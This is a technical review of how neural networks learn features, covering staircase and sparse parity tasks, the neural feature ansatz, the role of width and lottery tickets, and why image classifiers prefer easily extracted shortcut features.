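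Yang and Hu proposed an alternative, the maximal update parameterisation, in which every layer changes as much as it can while keeping the outputs from growing without limit. They tested it on Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. The infinitely wide kernel network gave US cities and states essentially random positions, while the infinitely wide feature-learning network separated the cities from the states. The feature-learning network also outperformed both the kernel network and networks of ordinary width, which came closer to it as they got wider.

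Features need to stay diverse as they change during training, but the neurons could all learn the same feature. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compares several scaling rules and finds that features change but lose their diversity under one of them, while under the maximal update rule they change and stay diverse.

Yang and Hu stress that their result concerns the infinite-width limit, so it does not rule out feature learning in real networks with standard scaling. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) reports that standard scaling is still the dominant choice in practice, and suggests that these networks learn features because they have finite width and take larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows.

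### What the first steps do to one neuron

To work out where features go if they move, consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x), where neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ. The labels are +1 and −1, the loss is logistic, and the initial weights are small enough that every score f(x) is close to zero.

At a score of zero, the slope of the logistic loss is −y/2. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent changes a neuron's incoming weights by

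Δw = (ηa/2) × the average, over all training examples, of yx if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't

The component of this vector for input k depends on the average of yxₖ, which measures how strongly that input correlates with the label. A neuron therefore turns towards the inputs that predict +1 if its outgoing weight is positive, and towards those that predict −1 if it is negative.

In the earlier example of cows and grass, suppose one input is +1 for grass and −1 for no grass, and matches the label in 95% of pictures. A second input encodes the animal's shape and matches the label in 90%, and a third is unrelated to cows. The averages of yxₖ are 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for grass, 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for shape, and zero for the third input. (If the inputs' errors are independent, the averages are the same over the half of the pictures that activate the neuron.) The neuron's weight vector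 therefore turns towards both useful inputs, and slightly more towards grass.

This calculation also explains why small initial weights lead to rich training. Early steps add to w only along the direction of the average, so a neuron turns towards that direction as it grows. A neuron that starts at right angles to the direction ends up within 6 degrees of it if the neuron grows tenfold before the loss changes much, but is still 82 degrees away if it grows by only 1%. Tiny weights have to grow a great deal before the network's scores reach a useful size, which gives its neurons time to turn. A network with large weights can fit the labels before its neurons have turned far.

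Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, describe two phases of training from small initial weights. The neurons first line up with directions like this one while the loss hardly falls. Then the loss drops, and the network behaves approximately like a linear classifier with a growing margin.

### How one learned feature exposes the next

Many useful features have no correlation with the label on their own. Staircase functions show how gradient descent can still find some of them. Take inputs that are each +1 or −1 at random, and let the target be

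y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

There may be a hundred inputs, of which only the first three are relevant. The table gives the average of yxₖ over all examples, then over the examples that activate a neuron at two later stages of training.

| Examples in the average | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Any irrelevant input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Those with x₁ = +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Those with x₁ = x₂ = +1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

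At first only x₁ correlates with the target, so neurons develop a weight on x₁. Once this weight dominates, a neuron is active only when x₁ is +1. On those examples the target equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, so x₂ now correlates with the target, and the neuron develops a weight on x₂ as well. When the two weights are equal, the neuron is active only if both inputs are +1. On those examples the target equals 2 + x₃, so x₃ now correlates with it.

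The same neuron has also created a new feature. For inputs of ±1,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = ½(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)

so the output layer can now use the product x₁x₂, which no single input contains. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, propose a similar principle for deeper networks. If a layer amplifies some feature, the nonlinearity that follows tends to amplify more complex features built from it. They present this as a heuristic that agrees with their experiments and leave a general proof for later.

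In practice, the steps are less distinct. A neuron's random initial weights give x₂ a small correlation from the start, though with a hundred inputs it is typically less than a tenth of the correlation for x₁. A finite sample adds chance correlations of about 0.05 for 1,000 examples. A signal of size 1 is still much larger than both. Without the first two terms, there would be no such signal to start the process, and the remaining product x₁x₂x₃ (a parity function) is much harder to learn.

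The staircase does not help a lazy network, because the network's kernel is fixed before training. In a wide network with random weights, the kernel treats all inputs alike, so it does not favour x₁x₂x₃ over any other product of three inputs. A hundred inputs can form 161,700 such products.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared networks with their tangent kernels in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. On staircase functions, the networks began to outperform the kernels at about 1,000 training examples, and then did so by orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a wide convolutional network and its kernel improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples. The advantage of learning features therefore depends heavily on whether the target has a structure that a network can learn in steps.

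### The neural feature ansatz

It would be useful to have a formula for the features at the end of training. The neural feature ansatz is a proposed one for the first layer. (An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution.) As Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, state it, the trained network satisfies

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ (average of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ over the training examples)^α

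for some positive power α. On the left, W₁ holds the first layer's weights, and W₁ᵀW₁ records how heavily that layer weights each input and each combination of inputs. On the right, ∇ₓf lists how much the network's output changes when each input changes slightly. If the ansatz holds, the first layer gives most weight to the inputs that most affect the network's own output, whether or not these are the inputs that people wanted it to use.

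Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2024 that the ansatz holds approximately in many kinds of trained network, including transformers, the type behind most language models. They proved it, with α = ½, only for two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix and then another with no nonlinearity in between.

Tansley and colleagues extended the proof to linear networks with any number of layers L, and found that the power is 1/L. They assume infinitely small steps and a balanced start, which for two layers means W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Training preserves this balance. The matrix of sensitivities is then

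W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

and taking the square root gives the ansatz. With more layers, the same substitution repeats until only powers of W₁ᵀW₁ remain. Intuitively, balanced layers share the work equally. Suppose one output depends only on x₁, another only on x₂, and the first dependence is 16 times as strong. Each of two layers then amplifies x₁ by 4 times as much as x₂, while each of four layers needs to amplify it by only twice as much.

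Weight decay steadily shrinks all the weights, and if the layers start out unbalanced, it removes the imbalance exponentially fast. In one five-layer example trained with weight decay, the similarity between the two sides of the ansatz rose from 0.915 to 1.000.

For nonlinear networks, the ansatz can fail even when the network computes the target exactly. Tansley and colleagues consider the target ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of signs. Two neurons can compute it exactly, one for x₁ and one for x₂, and then W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix. But each neuron is active on half the examples and both are active on a quarter, so the average on the right-hand side has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it. No positive power of that matrix is proportional to W₁ᵀW₁.

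Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero does not change the function, but it makes the ansatz hold exactly with α = 1. Whether the ansatz holds can therefore depend on neurons that do not affect any prediction.

The ansatz also has no direct link to accuracy, since adding a large constant to a correct function makes every prediction wrong without changing the function's sensitivities. Even so, the low-dimensional pattern often survives in nonlinear networks. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks on targets that depended on only 5 directions among 20 inputs, and the first layer concentrated on a similarly small number of directions. The match was closer with 8,192 examples than with 2,048. The ansatz is probably an approximate regularity that still needs an explanation outside linear networks.

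### More feature learning isn't always better

The staircase results suggest that a network should generalise better the more its features change. Göring and colleagues tested this by separating the strength of feature learning (how much the features change) from its quality. They define quality as the test error of the network's initial tangent kernel minus the test error of the trained network.

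To test whether measures of the strength of feature learning also track the quality of the features, researchers trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. A measure that tracks quality should clearly separate the two cases. The change in the tangent kernel didn't separate them for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It did at first for staircase functions, where it rose at around 3,000 examples only when the labels were true. But rescaling the network's output by a factor of 100 removed this difference while having little effect on test error. A second measure, based on how few last-layer features account for the output, didn't separate true from shuffled labels on either CIFAR-10 or the staircase functions.

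A third measure, which estimates how much of a layer is used for each feature alone, did somewhat better. With 20,000 staircase examples and true labels, the first layer represented a few inputs and ignored most of the others, which is the right solution. This pattern didn't appear with shuffled labels, but it faded in deeper layers and depended on the output scale.

These results make sense because even random labels have chance correlations with the inputs in a finite sample, and gradient descent turns neurons towards them. The experiments show that the amount of change in a network's features is a poor guide to the value of that change. They don't show that feature learning is unimportant, since the same networks needed it to learn staircase functions. They also define quality using ordinary test error, so a network that learned to detect grass when its kernel couldn't would score well.

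Rich training can even do worse than lazy training. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2023) report this on standard image sets for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every pixel. They argue that this happens because rich training leaves these networks with few active features, which makes the learned function less smooth. A slightly stretched picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so smoothness under small deformations helps. They confirmed that deforming the images changed the lazy networks' predictions less than the rich networks' predictions.

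Their theory predicts that, for an extremely smooth random target with many inputs, doubling the data cuts a lazy network's error to about a quarter, but a rich network's only to about half. Modern image architectures, by contrast, benefit from learning features, as Chizat and colleagues also found. The architecture therefore affects whether rich training helps, even on the same images.

Yeom and colleagues looked for the best amount of feature learning in standard image networks. They multiplied the network's output by a factor c, where a smaller c means more feature learning, and tried many values of c and of the step size. Every network they compared had fitted more than 99% of its training examples. For one network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the best test accuracy was 53.57% at the default c = 1 and 59.76% at c = 1/16, and it fell again at smaller values. All four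 architectures did best at an intermediate value of c.

The usual belief is partly right, because richer training than the default brought a gain of six points. Yeom and colleagues attribute the later decline to what they call over-alignment. With very small initial weights, neurons line up almost perfectly with the average of the training examples in a class, which is only an estimate of the direction that separates the classes. In one of their simulations, each input has 128 numbers, each with noise of size 1, and the true signal has length 1.5. The average of 25 examples from one class would typically point about 56 degrees away from the signal. With a hundred times as many examples, the angle would fall to about 9 degrees.

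Somewhat larger initial weights let the neurons settle elsewhere more freely, which helps until the network starts to overfit. The theory implies that the best training is richer when there is more data, and the optimum in small convolutional networks shifted the same way.

The theory covers two-layer networks and makes the strict assumption that training examples of the same class all point in broadly similar directions. It also gives only an upper bound on the error, so it makes it plausible that an intermediate output scale is best but doesn't prove this for deep networks. The experiments are stronger evidence, but Yeom and colleagues trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), momentum or weight decay. Most image classifiers use some of these, so their best output scale could be different.

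## What extra width contributes to finding features

Gradient descent can learn a staircase function because each feature it finds exposes the next. When there are no such intermediate features, a network has to find a whole combination of inputs at once, and the number of neurons can matter a great deal. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied an extreme case, the sparse parity task, in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*.

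### A feature that gives no partial signal

Suppose only k of n switches affect a light bulb, and flipping any one of those k always changes the bulb's state. Each training example gives a random setting of all n switches and the resulting state of the bulb. The task is to work out which k switches matter. If +1 and −1 stand for on and off, the label is the product of the k relevant inputs (or its negative), for instance y = x₁x₂x₃.

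Someone who has found x₁ and x₂ but not x₃ can't predict the label better than chance, because x₃ is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the label equals x₁x₂ on only half the examples. The same is true of every other incomplete set of relevant inputs, so finding two of the three improves accuracy no more than finding none.

A small amount of data is enough to identify the relevant inputs, but finding them is computationally hard. With 50 inputs and 3 relevant ones, there are 19,600 possible triples. Each wrong triple matches a random example with probability one half, so about 20 examples are usually enough to rule out every wrong triple. Researchers widely believe that a method that can tolerate some wrong labels can't be much faster than trying all the combinations.

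### The trade-off between width, data, steps and luck

Edelman and colleagues express this difficulty as a limit on gradient descent. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of training steps, m the number of examples behind each estimate of the slopes, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. For at least one choice of the relevant inputs,

chance of learning anything about them ≤ about 2rTm / C(n, k)

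leaving out logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the slopes contain worst-case errors about as large as those from random sampling.

The proof relies on each slope depending only weakly on the target, through its correlation with the true parity. If the slopes of the network's output are at most 1, the squares of one slope's correlations with all possible parities add up to at most 1, so the average square is at most 1/C(n, k). With 50 inputs and 10 relevant ones, C(n, k) is about 10.3 billion, and a typical correlation is about 0.00001. An estimate from m examples has an error of about 1/√m, so detecting the correlation in a single slope would take about 10 billion examples. More parameters and more steps mean more slopes, and so more chances that one has an unusually strong correlation.

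For example, a network with 1,000 parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on 1,000 examples, has at most about a 19% chance of success on this task. Doubling the parameters, the steps or the examples doubles the limit.

This shows only what is impossible, and extra neurons don't always help. They can't help in lazy training, because any fixed kernel needs a number of examples that grows as nᵏ, however wide the network is. Width can make up for a shortage of data on this task only if the features change during training.

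### Width as parallel search

To see how it can, take 50 inputs with 3 relevant ones, and suppose that each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on ten random inputs and 0 on the rest. The probability that a neuron covers all three relevant inputs is

(10 × 9 × 8) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.61%

With 100 neurons, the chance that at least one covers all three is 46%. With 750 neurons it is 99%.

Covering the relevant inputs matters because the first training step, as in the cow example, changes the weight on input xₖ in proportion to the average of yxₖ (counting examples that don't activate the neuron as zero). For the first relevant input, yx₁ equals x₂x₃, which averages zero over all examples. But a neuron that covers all three relevant inputs is active only when more of its ten inputs are +1 than −1, and on those examples x₂ and x₃ agree slightly more often than they differ. The average for x₁ is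 therefore about 0.014. It is about −0.006 for an irrelevant input that the neuron covers and exactly zero for an input it doesn't cover, so the weights on the three relevant inputs change the most. If a neuron covers only two of the relevant inputs, the first step changes only its weight on the third, and if it covers fewer, the step changes none of its input weights.

A neuron that starts with equal weights on all 50 inputs is certain to cover the right three, but its signal is much weaker:

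| Inputs per neuron at the start | Chance of covering all three | Neurons for a 99% chance | Average of yx₁ | Examples needed, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10% | 4,511 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 750 | 0.014 | about 6 |
| 24 | 10.3% | 43 | 0.0035 | about 100 |
| 50 | 100% | 1 | 0.0011 | about 960 |

Each neuron is a random guess about where to look, and gradient descent tests all the guesses at once. Narrow guesses need less data to test, but a network needs more of them to include a good one. More width adds little once the network almost certainly has a good guess. In the second row, going from 750 to 1,500 neurons only raises the chance of having one from 99% to 99.99%.

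Edelman and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off for even values of k, so their theorem doesn't cover the example with three relevant inputs, which only illustrates the idea. If each neuron starts on s inputs, with s well above k, the required width grows as (n/s)ᵏ and the required number of examples as (s/k)ᵏ⁻¹ n² log n. With s fixed, the number of examples grows only slightly faster than n², but the width has to grow as nᵏ. If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width doesn't have to grow with n, but the number of examples grows slightly faster than nᵏ⁺¹.

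A second theorem covers neurons that start connected to fewer than k inputs. If a neuron starts with s inputs and all of them are relevant, training only has to find the remaining k − s. The theorem shows that a good subnetwork exists after a single training step, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole network predicts well. Neither theorem covers the usual starting weights, which connect every neuron to every input with random strengths.

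The same search could also find a shortcut, and these results don't settle how width affects worst-group error.

### Parity experiments and real tables

Edelman and colleagues tested the trade-off in about 200,000 training runs. Their main experiments used 50 to 300 inputs, of which 3 or 4 were relevant, networks with 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons, and training sets of 100 to 1,000,000 examples. They trained each combination 50 times and counted a run as successful if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

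Wide networks succeeded with much smaller training sets than narrow ones, although capacity bounds would suggest the opposite. At some dataset sizes, increasing the width raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Extra width never reduced the success rate by more than chance would explain, and wider networks also needed fewer steps. The pattern also appeared with the usual starting weights, which the theorems don't cover. Starting each neuron on just two inputs worked better, though.

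More data helped less reliably. In some settings, the success rate fell as the training set grew, then recovered as the set grew further. Edelman and colleagues don't explain this drop, but they found that it depended on the strength of weight decay and disappeared in wider networks. With barely enough data, some networks fitted the training examples long before they could predict new ones, a delay called grokking.

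The researchers also tested networks on 16 real classification tasks that use tables of numbers, such as credit records or particle physics measurements. Such tables often have many uninformative columns and a few in which a small change can abruptly change the correct answer, so they somewhat resemble parity. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, often beat neural networks on such data. Wider networks did better in almost every case, including when the researchers kept only a small fraction of the training data.

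The comparison with random forests was less favourable. On the full datasets, the best network had a lower median error than the best forest on 7 tasks and a higher one on 8, with one tie. With 1% of the training data, the forests did better on 14 of the 16 tasks, though some of the gaps were small. Extra width helped networks learn from small tabular datasets, but not enough to replace forests where data was scarcest. Edelman and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Parallel search would produce a steady benefit from width, but the benefit could have other causes, and they tested for lucky neurons only on parity.

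### The lottery ticket hypothesis

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) introduced the idea that a large network succeeds because part of it starts out lucky. It proposes that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy, in no more training steps, when trained alone from its original starting weights. The paper calls such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

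To find a ticket, they trained the full network, deleted a fraction of its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original starting values, and trained again. Repeating this cycle gave smaller tickets. On handwritten digits, a network with 266,000 weights still worked well with 79% of them removed. This ticket reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network did. With new random starting weights, the same ticket took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss as it had with the original ones, and was half a percentage point less accurate. In three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the best tickets were over 3 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

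These results show that a small network can learn the task if it has the right connections and starting weights, but not how the full network learns it. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that stochastic gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, and that larger networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They call this conjecture untested.

Pruning is a poor test of whether extra width helps by making a lucky starting subnetwork more likely, because researchers use a trained network to choose which connections to keep. The structure of the resulting subnetwork, called a winning ticket, therefore contains information from the training data that no random subnetwork has at the start. Frankle and Carbin also found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, so their starting values weren't simply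 close to good final ones.

The results are also less clear for deeper networks. With a standard step size of 0.1, the method found no winning tickets in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. At 0.01, the best tickets reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the full network at 0.1. Raising the step size gradually to 0.03 let tickets with 27% of the weights close that gap, but no setting that Frankle and Carbin tried worked at 0.1.

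Other researchers found in 2019 that a 19-layer network could lose up to 80% of its weights, be retrained from new random values, and still match its original accuracy. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that the original starting weights mattered when they pruned further. Lucky starting weights therefore seem necessary only for very small subnetworks, at least in this architecture.

*Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) notes that researchers don't know whether such subnetworks exist in general at random initialisation, although they have found them after briefly training the full network. *Pixelated Butterfly* (2021) cites a related finding that subnetworks reach full accuracy only if training is stable against the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. The first few steps of training the full network may therefore do something that selecting a subnetwork at the start can't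 replace. Existing proofs that large enough random networks contain good subnetworks don't show that gradient descent uses them. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) also reports that the field lacks an agreed experimental setting, which makes results hard to compare.

The evidence for lucky parts is better in the parity task. Edelman and colleagues trained a network with 100 neurons on 50 inputs, of which 5 were relevant, and then kept only the 5 neurons with the largest weights. When they reset these neurons to their starting weights and trained them alone, the neurons quickly learned the task. Most groups of 5 neurons with new random weights didn't. The theory also explains that a neuron is lucky if its starting weights are on relevant inputs. Nobody has an equally precise explanation for the tickets in image networks.

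### Escaping a solution at zero

Width can also help when every neuron faces the same obstacle. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) gives an example from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers train these models by adding noise to real data and adjusting the model until it predicts the noise well.

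Bardone and colleagues used synthetic data in which each example is a list of 100 numbers. The numbers look like noise except along one hidden direction, where the examples fall into two groups. The data have the same mean and variance along this direction as along any other, so pairwise correlations between the numbers don't reveal it. Their simplest model has a single neuron whose weight vector w has to turn towards the hidden direction.

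Two forces act on w during ordinary gradient descent. One pulls it towards the hidden direction with a strength proportional to α³, where α measures how closely w lines up with that direction. A random start in 100 dimensions gives α ≈ 0.1, so α³ is only about 0.001. The other force shrinks w towards zero and isn't weak at the start. Bardone and colleagues prove that for many choices of the neuron's nonlinear function, the shrinking force is stronger in high dimensions, so the weights collapse towards zero, where the neuron contributes nothing. This happens even with the function that would give the best possible predictions if w pointed the right way.

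In their experiments, a network with one neuron stayed stuck at zero, while a network with 100 neurons found the hidden direction. The wide network succeeded with both plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, so the choice of optimiser doesn't explain the difference. The wide network was larger than the task required, but the experiments used fresh examples throughout, so it had no fixed training set to memorise.

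It isn't clear why width helps here. Parallel search doesn't obviously explain it, since each neuron on its own would be pulled towards zero. Bardone and colleagues suggest that neurons in a wide network may repel each other, which would counteract the collapse, but they leave this open. A single neuron can also find the direction if the training method holds the length of w fixed, although this takes more examples than the cube of the input size, which is a million here. Extra layers also helped networks with some nonlinear functions, but harmed networks with another.

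### Width in realistic networks

The best measurements outside toy tasks are in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained image and language networks of many widths using the maximal update scaling, which keeps features changing during training however wide the network is. Most runs used new or nearly new data at each step, so memorisation had little effect.

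Beyond a certain width, the networks behaved almost identically. They had similar losses, gave similar outputs on individual test examples, and developed similar internal features. The width at which this happened depended on the task:

| Training data | Width at which behaviour nearly stopped changing |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images), one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, four passes with altered copies | about 512 |
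| Wikitext-103 (text), one pass | about 4,000 |

For the image networks, width means the number of filters in a layer. All three widths are within the range developers use, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a width of 12,288. If these networks depended on a few rare neurons, different random starting weights should often lead to different results. The close agreement suggests that luck matters little at these widths, although it could still matter in narrower networks or for rare features that have little effect on the overall loss.

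The agreement also depends on how long training lasts. On ImageNet and text, narrow networks matched wide ones early on and then gradually fell behind. The final training loss closely followed the formula

loss = C × N^(−β) + D

where N is the width and C, β and D are constants fitted to each task. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches D. With the amount of training fixed, no increase in width can take the loss below that level.

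Vyas and colleagues also tested whether width helps only by averaging out the effects of random starting weights. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks improved predictions, but a single wide network still did better. This doesn't rule out parallel search, because averaging also dilutes the output of any one lucky network. Vyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation. In a lazily trained toy model, narrow networks learned each pattern about as fast as wide ones, but for the narrow networks, more of the target consisted of slowly learned patterns. They found signs of the same effect in trained image networks.

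Wider networks did not always do better when training repeated the same data. On 50,000 images with half the labels corrupted, some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones on test data.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, examined what width adds in language models, again with the maximal update scaling. They separated the few directions in each parameter update that reduced the loss most from the rest. The leading directions produced most of the improvement, and about the same amount at every width. The remaining directions produced more improvement in wider networks, especially late in training, and this extra improvement was mainly on hard examples. The split was less clear with Muon, a newer optimiser, which spread the improvement over many directions.

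This fits the idea that a modest width is enough for the main features and extra width helps with the rest. But Ghosh and colleagues measured reductions in loss and didn't identify features, so the wider models may have found new features or just used the same ones more precisely.

Width can also make no difference. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) cites a proof that, with this scaling, the equations for training a two-layer linear network on one example don't contain the width. That task requires no search, whereas search is what makes sparse parity difficult. Realistic tasks probably lie between the two, but the direct evidence for parallel search and for escape from zero still comes only from synthetic data.

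## Why networks prefer features that are easy to extract

In a sparse parity task, only one feature is useful, and the difficulty is finding it. Most photographs contain several useful features, such as an animal's outline, its fur and the grass behind it, and a network can reach high accuracy with only some of them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses two properties to explain which features a network uses. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

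Predictivity alone can explain the earlier grass detector, because grass matched the label more often than the animal's shape did. Availability matters when a network relies on a less predictive feature because it is easier to extract.

### An experiment with two features

Hermann and colleagues tested this with artificial data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two underlying numbers, c for the intended feature and s for the shortcut. Each number varies around +μ if the label is +1 and around −μ if it is −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The larger μ is, the more often the number's sign matches the label, and so the more predictive the feature is. The intended feature always has a predictivity of 0.9, which requires a μ of about 1.28. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has a μ of about 1.04.

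The network receives a list of 100 numbers that contains both features:

x = a·c·u + b·s·v

Here u and v are random directions of length 1, and a and b are amplification factors. The ratio b/a controls the shortcut's availability. If it is 64, the shortcut makes the input vary 64 times as much as the intended feature does. After amplification, c and s can both still be calculated exactly from x. The training set had 3,200 examples, and the standard network had eight hidden layers of 128 neurons.

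Some use of the shortcut is justified, because two imperfect features together can predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the optimal classifier for the same data. For a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the intended feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. It is right about 90.7% of the time, less than a percentage point more often than the intended feature alone. These figures are the same at any amplification.

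To measure what a network relies on, the researchers gave it 900 test inputs that evenly covered the combinations of c and s. If ŷ is the predicted label, its reliance on the shortcut is

|average of ŷ × sign(s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(c)|

Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the intended feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. In the case above, the optimal classifier has a reliance of about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would have a shortcut bias of about 0.67.

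When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive than the other feature.

Linear models stayed close to the optimal classifier, because least squares with this much data gives an amplified feature a smaller weight. A single hidden layer of nonlinear neurons was enough to create a shortcut bias. In another test, with a predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, the bias increased with the number of layers. Hermann and colleagues also varied width in this test, but the trend they report is for depth.

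Scrambling one feature can also make the other more available. In another test, the researchers amplified both features equally but scrambled the intended one by passing it through several layers of a random network. The trained networks then favoured the shortcut, which needed less unscrambling.

### Why a nonlinear layer makes a difference

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks with the neural tangent kernel, which describes lazy training. They calculate how sensitive the learned function is to a small change in each feature's amplification. In a linear network, it is equally sensitive to both features. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the sensitivities differ, and the larger one belongs to the feature with the larger value of

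amplification × μ

If two features are equally predictive, the more amplified one has more influence. By this rule, a shortcut with a μ of 1.04 outweighs an intended feature with a μ of 1.28 once the shortcut is amplified about 1.24 times as much.

That threshold is not a reliable prediction for real networks. The calculation replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative. It also assumes that examples with the same label lie very close together. Either feature would then classify almost perfectly, so the theorem is a poor description of a shortcut that is wrong 15% of the time. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but this argument can't establish that, and the experiments are better evidence.

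The kernel argument also leaves out rich training, in which a network's features change. Morwani, Batra and colleagues prove a related result for this case in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). Suppose the first input is at least 1 for one label and at most −1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the labels. The second input is near zero for one label and near either +1 or −1 for the other, so separating them takes two thresholds. Either input alone is enough for perfect accuracy. Morwani and colleagues show that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only the first input, however many inputs like the second there are.

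The proof uses an earlier theorem that such a network reaches the maximum-margin solution if training converges. Morwani and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent of each other given the label, and that training uses infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin solution puts all the weight on the first input. This happens without amplification, so a feature can be more available just because a simpler function extracts it.

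### Availability in pictures

A feature in an image can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures with a circle and a square, and used the colour of each shape as one of the two features. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on these pictures. The network relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle even if the square was more predictive.

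They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds, where the task was to tell water birds from land birds. The bird indicated the label with a predictivity of 0.99. As they made the background more predictive, the network misclassified many more birds on the "wrong" background, and the increase was far greater than for an optimal classifier.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available than the bird. This would be circular if their only evidence were the network's excessive reliance on the background, because availability is meant to explain that reliance. Their next experiments avoid this problem by changing a visible property of the pictures before training. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or taking the colour out of the background all improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. Similar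 changes had an effect when they trained only the last layer of a network that had already learned its features from ImageNet.

### When several features are equally predictive

Availability should be easiest to see when every feature predicts the label perfectly. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) created such a case with pictures of simple figures that varied in shape, colour, scale and orientation. These properties always changed together in the training set, so any one of them was enough to identify the class. For example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, and class 2 only medium-sized green ellipses.

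The researchers then tested each network on pictures that mixed the properties. For instance, a network that assigned a small green ellipse to class 1 had used scale. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour determines the correct answer and about 33% when any other property does.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. They repeated training ten times from different random weights. All three architectures relied almost entirely on colour. The convolutional network also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When they stopped colour from predicting the label, scale became the most used property.

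On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age, though these preferences were less extreme than for the simple shapes. None of the three properties fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where all three agreed, so the networks probably used some other property too. Even so, the result shows how a network could depend on ethnicity when age would have predicted the label just as well.

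To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked at the space of possible parameter settings. If more of the settings that fit the training data use colour than orientation, training is more likely to end at one that uses colour. They tested this by taking a network that used one property, shifting its parameters by a random amount and retraining it. They used the size of the shift needed to make the network abandon that property as a rough measure of how much of the surrounding space led back to the same solution.

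They also estimated how complex each property was by finding the smallest version of the convolutional network that could fit that property's labels with less than 1% error.

| Property | Order of use in the convolutional network | Parameters needed to fit the labels | Order by size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | about 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | about 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | about 17,600 | 2 |
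| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

The order of complexity exactly matches the order of use. This supports the idea that simplicity bias, which helps networks generalise, also leads them to rely on shortcuts. But the table covers only four properties, and different properties might be simple for a different kind of network.

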